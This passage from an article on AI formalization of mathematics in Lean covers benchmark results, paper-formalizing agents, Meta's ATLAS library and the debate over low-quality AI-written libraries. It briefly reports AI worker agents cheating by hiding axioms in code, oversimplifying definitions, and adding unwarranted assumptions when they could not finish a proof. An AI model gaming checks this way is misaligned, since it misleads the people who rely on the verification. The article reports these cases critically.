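The software around a model also affects how long it keeps working on a proof. Opus 5 attempted all the tasks twice, solving 211 in the benchmark's standard setup and 218 in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It proved Bézout's theorem, which counts the points where two algebraic curves meet, only in Claude Code. It had stopped after 442 lines in the standard setup with the central algebra unfinished, but wrote 1,740 lines in Claude Code and completed the proof. The first failure didn't mean that Opus 5 was unable to formalize the theorem. Similarly, a failed formalization of a new AI proof is weak evidence that the proof is wrong.

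### How much depends on the subject

Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on a theorem's field than on whether a model can build the missing theory. To measure that theory, they removed unused code from Astra's 281 accepted solutions and counted the remaining lines. Of those 126,388 lines, 118,853 (about 94%) were in supporting definitions and lemmas, and the rest were in the proofs that the tasks asked for. The median solution had 300 lines, with three new definitions and 20 new lemmas.

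The 94% figure probably overstates how much theory Mathlib lacked. People writing long Lean proofs routinely split them into lemmas, which count as supporting code here even when they are too specific to one argument to belong in a library. New definitions are a better sign of missing theory, and 73% of Astra's solutions contained at least one.

Tasks that needed more code also tended to be harder. Across Astra's solutions, the rank correlation between solution length and the number of models that solved the task was −0.84, where −1 would mean that the longer the solution, the fewer models solved the task. But a solution could be long mainly because its argument is long, rather than because Mathlib lacks the theory it needs.

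The number of holes is weaker evidence. On average, the models solved 66.4% of the single-hole tasks and 32.5% of those with several holes. But a multi-hole task fails if any one of its proofs fails. If each proof were as hard as a single-hole task and succeeded or failed independently of the others, the models would have solved only about a fifth of the multi-hole tasks, so the need for several proofs could account for the whole drop.

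The results for individual sources show that the subject does make a difference:

| Source | Tasks | Solved by Astra | Average of the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional statistics | 25 | 25 | 93% |
| Partial differential equations | 8 | 8 | 86% |
| The Stacks Project | 32 | 31 | 75% |
| Arithmetic geometry | 26 | 20 | 53% |
| Lie groups and algebras | 28 | 18 | 39% |
| Tensor categories | 13 | 13 | 36% |
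| Number theory | 24 | 18 | 28% |
| Algebraic topology | 16 | 10 | 26% |
| Elliptic curves | 27 | 11 | 23% |
| Algebraic geometry | 8 | 6 | 17% |

Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varies substantially between sources. They found that the models do not specialize in particular fields, so a source that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others too. This does not show that the field hardly matters.

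Even so, a source's field does not reliably predict how well the models did. They did far better on the Stacks Project, a large online reference work on algebraic geometry, than on an introductory course in the same subject. Their success rate was more than twice as high on Andrew Sutherland's arithmetic geometry course as on his elliptic curves course. Statistics had one of the higher success rates, although Coretto had found only one module for it in Mathlib in February. The models also did well on partial differential equations, a field in which Browning and colleagues had formalized few *Annals* theorems.

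The theory a particular theorem needs seems to matter more. Many bounds in high-dimensional statistics can be built from general probability theory, which Mathlib has. Coretto needed only 45 lines for one of them. A theorem about elliptic curves may depend on several layers of theory that nobody has formalized. Arnal and colleagues do not report solution length by source, so it is unclear how much of the variation between sources comes from missing theory.

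These results are evidence against dividing mathematics into fields that Lean can check and fields that it cannot. Astra solved all 13 tensor category tasks for at most $200 each, while no other model solved more than 5. Judging by the other models alone, one would probably have classed tensor categories as uncheckable. For theorems like these, a gap in Mathlib adds to the cost of a formal check, and a better model can make the check affordable without any change to the library.

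### What the benchmark leaves out

The tasks are close to Mathlib by design. Arnal and colleagues measured how close, using the statements of the 281 tasks that Astra solved. The median statement relied on 22 lines of code outside Mathlib, and about 65% of the terms it used directly came from Mathlib. The most any statement needed was 293 lines, far fewer than the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups. No such figures exist for the 60 tasks that Astra failed, so it is unclear whether those were further from Mathlib.

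Arnal and colleagues point out that the benchmark can include only what experts could express using Mathlib within a limited evaluation. None of the 24 sources is a course on Riemannian or symplectic geometry, where Mathlib has lacked even basic definitions.

Experts also supplied the statements, which AI systems often get wrong at research level. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *AIPROVER* that the best agent on the ShadowBench benchmark produced Lean code that compiled for 61.8% of the statements, but only 11.2% had the right meaning.

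Human review does not guarantee a correct statement either, as the AI audits of the *Annals* statements showed. If similar mistakes made the formal statements of a few of the 59 unsolved tasks false, no model could have solved those tasks.

The theorems are also well known, and the models may have seen their proofs in training. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it, while Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without. Both models used less computing for this test than for their main scores. Arnal and colleagues attribute the small difference to how much mathematics the models already know. That knowledge would help less with a new AI proof.

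The benchmark's authors had corrected at least one error before the models started. It was in a formula for the smallest value of a function F that assigns a number to each subset of a finite set V:

min F = F(V) − min ‖s‖₁.

Here s ranges over certain lists of numbers derived from F, and ‖s‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. Suppose V has one element, F(V) = −1, and F is 0 on the empty set. The only such list contains just −1, so the formula gives −1 − 1 = −2, but the smallest value of F is −1. The correct formula halves both terms on the right. In a new paper, the model would have to detect such a mistake itself.

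Finally, the tasks are small. Astra's longest solution had 2,640 lines in use, whereas Theo needed 14,831 for the Erdős counterexample, even with two theorems assumed. The average of $74 per solved task therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of something like class field theory. The 82% success rate is probably also higher than it would be for new research proofs at the same budget.

### Agents that formalize research papers

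Systems that work from research papers face some of the difficulties that AutoformBench leaves out, because they have to write the statements as well as the proofs. They handle missing theory in different ways. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that formalized 20 papers on mathematical optimization. Beforehand, another AI system had formalized part of a standard textbook, which supplied many of the definitions and results that Mathlib lacked.

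All 20 projects compiled with no "sorry". Four experts, with two reading each paper, judged 473 of the 494 formal statements (95.7%) faithful to the source. The other 21 had also passed an AI check of their meaning. One of them should have stated that a moving point converges in a strong sense if a certain property holds. The Lean version assumed the property and then concluded it, so the proof was trivial.

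In Paper2Lean, the system can produce an unfaithful statement when it cannot complete a proof. After repeated failures, it may add an assumption if it decides that the paper left one out. Sometimes this restores a condition that the paper states elsewhere, but in one case the system assumed key facts that it should have proved.

Theo assumes the results that a paper cites, although it sometimes proves them later. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues put Theo's cost at $438 to $4,527 per paper at list prices, and $13,681 for all seven. They paid about $1,200 because they used flat-rate subscriptions. The cheapest paper was OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which is that any network with no bridges has a collection of cycles that uses every link exactly twice. The most expensive was a 2010 paper on separating a mixture of two bell curves.

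Both of those formalizations assume three older theorems, so the number of assumptions is a poor predictor of the price. The two papers that needed no assumptions cost $1,240 and $1,697. For one of them, Theo proved two cited results from scratch. The prices cover only the papers' main theorems, not the algorithms that some papers present.

Jana and colleagues built AIProver, which formalizes single theorems and writes any missing definitions. They tested it on 771 theorems with no public Lean version: 700 from the Mizar library and 71 from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. They counted a theorem as solved if at least one of four attempts produced a complete proof and AI judges agreed that the statement had the right meaning.

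AIProver solved 36.7% of the theorems on its own. Claude Code with Opus 5 solved 41.9% alone and 79.8% with AIProver. The combination produced code that compiled for every theorem, so success depended on the meaning of the statement. Results also varied by field, with 95% solved in algebra, 92% in number theory, and 71% in logic, set theory and computability. Jana and colleagues do not measure how much of this variation comes from missing definitions.

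| System | Material | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper2Lean | 20 optimization papers | 95.7% of statements faithful | 11 to 275 million tokens per paper |
| Theo | Main theorems of 7 papers | All formalized, 5 with assumptions | $438 to $4,527 per paper |
| AIProver alone | 771 single theorems | 36.7% solved | $0.32 per attempt |
| AIProver with Claude Code | 771 single theorems | 79.8% solved | $1.55 per attempt |

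The table does not rank the systems. *From Solvers to Research* warns that benchmark scores and completed projects are different achievements that cannot be placed on one scale. Paper2Lean's token counts leave out the work of building its supporting library, and Theo would have cost more if it had proved every cited theorem.

The success rates on whole papers may also be biased, because a team can choose papers that suit its system. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a more demanding comparison, in which its agents formalized all seven target theorems from two recent papers on Erdős problems, while a commercial agent failed. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate.

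Many research papers also need repairs before anyone can formalize them. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that works with a paper's authors and asks them to approve any substantial change to a main result. Its developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, on the effects of treatments in extreme conditions, five of seven results did not hold as printed. In another, 15 of 29 results needed some revision.

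The first paper's main formula relied on comparing treated and untreated cases. Its proof needed the comparison to be fair among cases with the same recorded characteristics and the same unobserved noise, but the paper had assumed only that it was fair among cases with the same recorded characteristics. In a counterexample, the formula gave an effect of 3/2 when the true effect was 3/4. The authors accepted a version with the extra condition. An AI system working alone could have chosen a different repair and proved a theorem the authors did not intend.

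PaperFormalizer usually leaves cited results as assumptions, because formalizing them can take too much time and money. Authors can also add these results to a personal toolkit and reuse them in later papers. *EconCSLib* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole field with a shared library of concepts that recur in papers on economics and computation.

AutoformBench does not measure the savings from such reuse. Every task starts from the same version of Mathlib, so a model that needs one missing lemma in ten tasks has to write it ten times. The benchmark's costs are therefore closer to those of formalizing the first paper in a neglected field than the tenth.

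## AI-written libraries and Mathlib's human review

AI systems can write the theory that one proof needs, but the next proof becomes easier to check only if its author can find that theory and build on it. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, describes the problem as a race between two growth rates. He supposes that new mathematics grows exponentially at a rate δ and that formal libraries grow exponentially at a rate ε. After t years, the share of mathematics that the libraries contain is then proportional to

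e^((ε − δ)t).

His impression in September 2025 was that δ > ε. If that continues, the formalized share will keep shrinking unless AI raises ε. He measured neither rate, but as an analytic number theorist he knew that the libraries were far behind in his own field. They lacked what he needed to even state most of the theorems that interested him.

### Mathlib's growth and AI output

Mathlib's growth rate is easier to estimate than that of research. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted 2.36 million lines in a recent version. Mathlib began in 2017, so it has grown by an average of about 260,000 lines a year, or 11% of its present size. Meta's slides, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, describe this growth as still only linear, even after the arrival of AI coding agents. If Mathlib adds the same number of lines every year, its percentage growth rate falls, so research growing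 at any constant percentage rate would eventually outgrow it.

It isn't clear that δ is already ahead. Mathematics would have to double in less than seven years to grow by more than 11% a year, which seems too fast for human authors. Mathlib's small size may be a bigger problem than the growth rates. Kontorovich thinks the libraries must grow by orders of magnitude before he can do research on top of them. At its average pace, Mathlib would take about 80 years to grow tenfold.

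AI systems write code much faster than Mathlib grows. Asher and Pellegrino counted 6.5 million lines in the AI-written library Tau Ceti, as many as Mathlib adds in 25 years at its average pace. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem wrote twice that many in eleven days.

Line counts are a poor measure of coverage, though, as two formalizations of the same topology textbook show. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026), by Josef Urban, describes how a single AI coding agent formalized material from the opening chapters at very low cost. Urban used Megalodon, an obscure proof assistant that the AI models had seen little of in training. Two months later, a team including Urban published a complete version for a different proof assistant, *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026). It covers all 39 sections of the book with 806 formal results in 85,472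 lines, about a third fewer than the incomplete version.

Neither project did much to extend what formal libraries cover. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) observes that earlier textbook projects worked on branches of mathematics that were already well formalized and mostly judged success by whether the kernel accepted the result.

### Meta's 26 textbooks

Meta tried to cover more ground. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, began with one graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, which 30,000 AI agents turned into 130,000 lines of Lean within a week. In May 2026, a team with many of the same members published a library called ATLAS, based on 26 textbooks and sets of course notes. Their paper, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, explains how the system works:

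1. A script lists every statement in the book that could be formalized.
2. An agent called the orchestrator turns the list into tasks and records which ones depend on others.
3. Worker agents write the definitions and proofs, each in a separate copy of the project.
4. A reviewer agent compares the code with the book and accepts or rejects it.
5. The system combines the accepted changes and checks that the whole project still compiles.
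6. A supervisor assesses the affected statements again and creates repair tasks for any that fall short.

When a task fails, another agent studies what happened and writes advice for the next attempt. In a test on a small book, the system completed 77% of the statements within a fixed budget with this agent and 57% without it. Each book took about a week. People sent at most a few messages of general advice a day, and stopped the run when each new success began to need far more computing than the last.

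The system formalized 2,855 of the 4,007 statements, or 71%. The amount of code it wrote varied enormously between books:

| Course | Statements formalized | Lines of Lean | Lines per formalized statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real analysis | 175 of 177 | 2,224 | 13 |
| Differential geometry | 112 of 147 | 8,942 | 80 |
| Boolean functions | 44 of 108 | 7,949 | 181 |
| Partial differential equations | 86 of 105 | 20,740 | 241 |
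| Lie groups | 74 of 185 | 50,594 | 684 |
| Buildings | 44 of 74 | 48,809 | 1,109 |
| All 26 courses | 2,855 of 4,007 | 483,918 | 169 |

Real analysis needed so little code presumably because Mathlib already has most of the course. The system used a quarter of all its computing on the Lie groups course but completed only 40% of the course. But Mathlib's coverage of a field did not reliably predict the success rate. The system formalized 76% of the statements in differential geometry, where Mathlib has large gaps, and only 41% in the course on Boolean functions.

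### How far to trust the 71%

AI models judged which statements counted as formalized. One judge scored how faithfully the Lean statement matched the book, another scored whether the proof was genuine, and a third scored the quality of the code. A statement needed at least 3 out of 5 from each judge to pass. It could pass even if its proof used another theorem from the book that the system had not proved, because only the unproved theorem counted as a failure. The 2,855 statements are therefore not all proved down to the axioms.

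Workers also cheated, for example by hiding axioms deep in the code. The instructions to reviewers warn about tricks such as giving a theorem Bézout's name but making its statement "True". Some workers oversimplified the definition of a difficult object, such as a manifold, which affected many of the statements that depended on it.

Mathematicians who know Lean checked one book, a course on algebraic combinatorics. They found most of the work solid, but not the hardest statements. Two of these relied on results that the system had added as axioms. One also used a faulty definition of an eigenvector, a vector v for which

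Av = λv

for some number λ. Mathematicians require v to be nonzero, and the Lean definition left this out. Since A0 = λ0 for every λ, the zero vector then counts as an eigenvector for every number.

In another case the system corrected the book's claim that certain numbers of absolute value 1 must be roots of unity, meaning that some positive power of each equals 1. The claim is false for (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1 but is not a root of unity. The formal version adds the missing condition that the number is an algebraic integer.

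Reuse is ATLAS's weakest point so far. The system formalized each book as a separate Lean project, without regard to the others. Three of them are number theory courses by Andrew Sutherland that presumably overlap, but nothing made the system use the same definitions in all three. The slides give one example of outside use, in which someone solved a problem from the lean-eval benchmark with material from ATLAS. By November, the library had grown to 1.8 million lines.

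### What Mathlib's reviewers add

Mathlib's human reviewers also check contributions that authors drafted with AI tools. Besides correct theorems, they want each concept to have one definition, general enough for later uses, and a small set of basic results that lets other authors work with it. For example, Mathlib constructs the real numbers from sequences of rational numbers, but Asher and Pellegrino point out that nearly all later files use only properties such as completeness. Someone could replace the construction without rewriting those files.

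A definition can also make later theorems impossible to state. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an AI system that plans its definitions before writing any code. Logicians prove theorems about all formulas, such as the theorem that every provable formula is true. Stating this theorem in Lean requires defining formulas as data. If an agent instead translates each formula directly into a Lean statement, the individual translations work, but the code has no definition of a formula with which to state the theorem.

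In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) asked AI agents to formalize a single result, Grothendieck's vanishing theorem. Under this theorem, a space's cohomology groups, which are algebraic measurements of the space, are zero above its dimension. Ilin and Nugent wrote the formal statement themselves, using only Mathlib's definitions, and gave the agents a textbook proof. After nine days, the agents had a complete formal proof of about 5,000 lines.

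One of the two, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the proof as if it were a contribution to a library. The agents had written 62 definitions, and only one was done properly. It extended to closed sets a construction that Mathlib already had for open sets. The reviewer's complaints about the others included:

- The agents defined finitely generated subsheaves only for abelian groups on a topological space, although the idea is much more general.
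- They gave a new name to the statement that n is less than the dimension of X. Lean's simplifier works with the form of an expression, so it can miss the ordinary inequality behind the name.
- They defined an object that Mathlib already had, under a long name that mentioned three concepts it had nothing to do with.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem, but anyone who wants to use the code for something else would have to translate between these definitions and the general ones. Ilin and Nugent think it can be easier to start again.

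The agents spent the next two weeks working through a checklist based on the review. They did well on specific requests, such as replacing several results of the form "if x = 0 then y = 0" with the stronger result x = y. But they rarely found similar weaknesses that the reviewer had not listed, and their definitions did not noticeably improve. The reviewer had also asked for a reusable set of results about cohomology, but the agents added a lemma whenever a proof needed one and ended up with a file of almost 800 lines.

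This is a single project from the spring of 2026, and one of its authors did the review. In November, Taylor wrote that the quality of AI-written Lean code had "improved dramatically" over nine months, but no one seems to have repeated the before-and-after review with a newer model.

Expert review also takes time that Mathlib's reviewers do not have. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* describes a limited supply of reviewers and a growing backlog of proposed changes to Mathlib, partly caused by AI coding tools. At one week per 5,000 lines, an expert would need 25 years to review Tau Ceti's 6.5 million lines.

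### The argument over a "sloplib"

In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) asked the Lean forum what would go wrong if AI systems built a second library of much lower quality than Mathlib. He was writing in February, before AI systems had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem or the Erdős counterexample. The systems would copy Mathlib, add any theory that people wanted, and maintain the result themselves. The proofs might be ten times as long as necessary, with pointless definitions, but they would be complete.

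His reason was missing definitions. AI systems were already solving Erdős problems in Lean, but they could not attempt problems from the Langlands program because Lean did not yet have the definitions needed to state them. A machine-maintained library might have those definitions much sooner than Mathlib. Buzzard wasn't proposing to build one, but he realized that he had no coherent argument against it.

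Other members of the forum had several:

- Anne Baanen expected that such a library would soon need many powerful machines just to compile, and Bryan Wang worried that it would no longer fit on an ordinary mathematician's computer.
- Joseph Myers thought that waste would multiply. If every proof is ten times too long, and AI systems also write ten times as many lemmas as they need, a development with n such layers could be 10ⁿ times too long.
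- Anatole Dedecker doubted that AI could prove much without Mathlib's careful design, and expected it to get into trouble when it had to build on its own definitions.
- Chris Henson said that checking whether AI-written definitions mean the right thing takes him significant effort. Buzzard thought that people would need to check only the important ones, which would not take long.
- Chris Birkbeck saw a possible testing ground for Mathlib, but also a danger to it. People might lose interest in writing a careful version of something that the other library already had, or get little credit for doing so.

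Later evidence counts against Dedecker's prediction, since the Fermat agents built many layers of theory on their own definitions. It also suggests that Myers's estimate was too pessimistic, at least for individual proofs. In Asher and Pellegrino's comparison, the median proof had 22 to 49 tokens of code in the AI-written libraries and 10 to 17 in the human-written ones. But the Fermat proof supports Wang's fear about size, and it contains much duplicated code.

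Henson's concern has become more serious as the libraries have grown. Buzzard's answer to him depends on being able to pick out the important definitions, which already take up about 5,600 lines for the classification of finite simple groups.

Wang also predicted that the AI companies would each keep their own version of such a library rather than cooperate. This has partly come true. Meta has ATLAS, Anthropic has the Fermat proof, and Axiom has separate projects for finite simple groups and for the Stacks Project. All of these are public, but a theorem in one does not automatically work with the definitions in another.

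### Tau Ceti as a shared library

Tau Ceti is close to what Buzzard described but has higher standards. Besides correctness, its AI reviewers check generality, reuse, naming and whether a contribution duplicates something already in the library. According to its introduction, Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions and regularly updates to new versions of Mathlib, with AI agents repairing whatever breaks. Its organizers will not submit its material to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors may adapt any of it and put it through human review.

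The project also lets users download compiled files, so they don't have to compile the library themselves. Its rules limit a new file to 1,250 lines and a single contribution to 3,000 added lines, which keeps out the giant files that Baanen expected.

Tau Ceti aims to cover foundational mathematics, roughly what graduate students at a specialist conference would know about, and leaves results from the last few years to separate projects. A library can help check new research without containing most of it, because a new paper typically relies on a shared body of definitions and older theorems, plus a few recent results. The shared part presumably grows more slowly than research as a whole, so a library may be able to keep up with it even if δ > ε in Kontorovich's model.

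TauCeti shows some early signs of reuse. Reservoir's *TauCeti* page lists nine packages that depend on the library, including the lean-eval benchmark, although two are versions of the same algebra software.

The Mathlib Initiative, which helped start Tau Ceti, is also behind Formal Frontier. Backlist's *Formal Frontier* entry describes it as an open-source project to make AI formalization useful to researchers. The project consists of 44 libraries drawn from textbooks and research papers, totaling 713,000 lines. When Asher and Pellegrino tried to build the libraries, ten did not compile completely.

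Another project, Lean Pool's *lean-pool*, is an archive for formalizations that don't fit into Mathlib. It replaces human review with automatic checks and language-model review. Contributors import material from Tau Ceti instead of copying it, which should prevent some duplication.

### How the AI-written libraries differ

Asher and Pellegrino compared four AI-written libraries with three human-written ones. CSLib, for computer science, and PhysLib, for physics, are written in Lean and reviewed by people. CSLib Frontier is an AI-written extension of CSLib.

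| Library | Written by | Lines | Code used exactly once | Instances | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 2,358,000 | 31% | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | People | 49,000 | 36% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | People | 207,000 | 43% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Formal Frontier | AI | 713,000 | 37% | 2.7% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 6,500,000 | 42% | 3.2% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1,836,000 | 51% | 0.8% | 18.7% |
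| ATLAS | AI | 1,805,000 | 61% | 1.2% | 37.1% |

The AI-written libraries are harder to build on than the human-written ones, both in their instances and in their private lemmas and definitions. An instance records in Lean that an object belongs to a general class. For example, once an instance records that a certain set with an operation is a group, Lean can apply every theorem about groups to it. Other files cannot use a private lemma or definition. Meta instructed ATLAS's workers in May to keep their supporting lemmas public, yet more than a third of the definitions and theorems in the later version are private.

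The division between the libraries is less clear when measured by actual reuse. The share of code used exactly once within the library is slightly smaller in Tau Ceti and Formal Frontier than in PhysLib. It is largest in ATLAS and CSLib Frontier, where most of this code is in chains of lemmas, each used only by the next.

AI-written proofs also establish more intermediate facts inside the proof, where no other theorem can use them. ATLAS has 3.22 of these per theorem and Tau Ceti has 0.89, compared with 0.21 in Mathlib. But Mathlib's contributors keep an archive of one-off proofs outside the main library, and it also has 0.89 per theorem. People who want only to prove one theorem therefore seem to establish facts this way about as often as Tau Ceti's agents do. The archive's different purpose does not explain the differences in private lemmas and instances, though, because the archive has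 few private lemmas and many instances.

These statistics don't show whether the definitions are good. Asher and Pellegrino have not yet tested whether the figures improve when somebody reorganizes a library well. The AI-written libraries are also much younger than Mathlib. An agent told to write fewer private lemmas could improve its score without making the library more useful.

Poor code organization may also hinder AI systems less than people. Ilin and Nugent suggest that an agent could still find a lemma it needs in a large collection of overly specific ones. Human readers need fewer, better-chosen results. A library might therefore be good enough for agents checking new proofs long before mathematicians would want to read it, provided someone has checked the definitions used in the theorem statements.

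### Specialists who build for their own field

Some mathematicians are building smaller libraries for the subjects they know best. David Muñoz-Lahoz maintains one for Banach lattices, which are spaces whose elements have both a size and an order. One example is the space of continuous functions on an interval, where f ≤ g means f(x) ≤ g(x) at every point. According to Taylor, Muñoz-Lahoz formalized one of the subject's fundamental theorems for fun in 2025. When he learned that AI could write Lean, he put the field's core theory into a library within two months and began teaching colleagues to contribute. More than a dozen people in the field have since used Lean to verify their papers.

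Taylor distinguishes this sort of work, in which a person guides the definitions and statements, from fully automatic formalization, which he uses to find out quickly whether a theorem is correct. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians who want to verify one result to concentrate on its statement, since the rest of the code only has to prove it, but they consider code quality paramount in a reusable library. The guide includes prompts for formalizing papers of up to 150 pages, as long as everything a paper depends on is in the paper itself or in Mathlib.

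A field library can supply what Mathlib lacks. The people who use its definitions every day are well placed to notice a wrong one, which makes the review that Henson worried about more manageable. However, neighbouring fields may define the same concept differently.

Formalizing a single theorem can also produce useful theory, but someone has to extract it. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* describes the formal proof of the sphere packing theorem as a mixture of manual and automatic formalization, and notes that projects like it target isolated theorems. The eight-dimensional proof relies on modular forms, which number theorists use for many other purposes. Number theorists will benefit fully only if the formal theory of modular forms is general enough for those purposes and is added to a library they use.

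### How to tell whether the gap is closing

If the libraries are catching up, formalizing each new research paper should require building less supporting theory. One could measure this by counting the definitions and lemmas that a paper's formal proof uses but no shared library contains. A falling count within one field over several years would be good evidence of progress.

The first complete formal proof of the Erdős counterexample had to include class field theory, which took up to 1.2 million lines. The next AI proof that relies on the theory should be able to import it. If an AI system writes the whole theory again instead, the first formalization will have verified one result without enlarging the shared library in practice.

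The count could also fall because newer models write shorter code or teams choose easier papers. It could stay high if an agent fails to find an existing lemma and writes its own. A fairer test would be to give the same model the same papers twice, once with Mathlib alone and once with an additional library such as Tau Ceti. Researchers could adapt AutoformBench for this test after removing any task whose theorem the additional library already proves. If the model solved more tasks at a lower cost with the additional library, the library would have helped, even if its code was untidy.

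Definitions need a separate count because people still have to check them. Browning and colleagues found that Mathlib had every definition needed to state 19% of the *Annals* theorems. Repeating their survey each year would show whether that share is rising. Each survey could report one figure for definitions that human experts have reviewed and another for all definitions in any public library. If only the second figure rose, AI systems could state and prove far more theorems, but mathematicians would have to take the meaning of many of them on trust.
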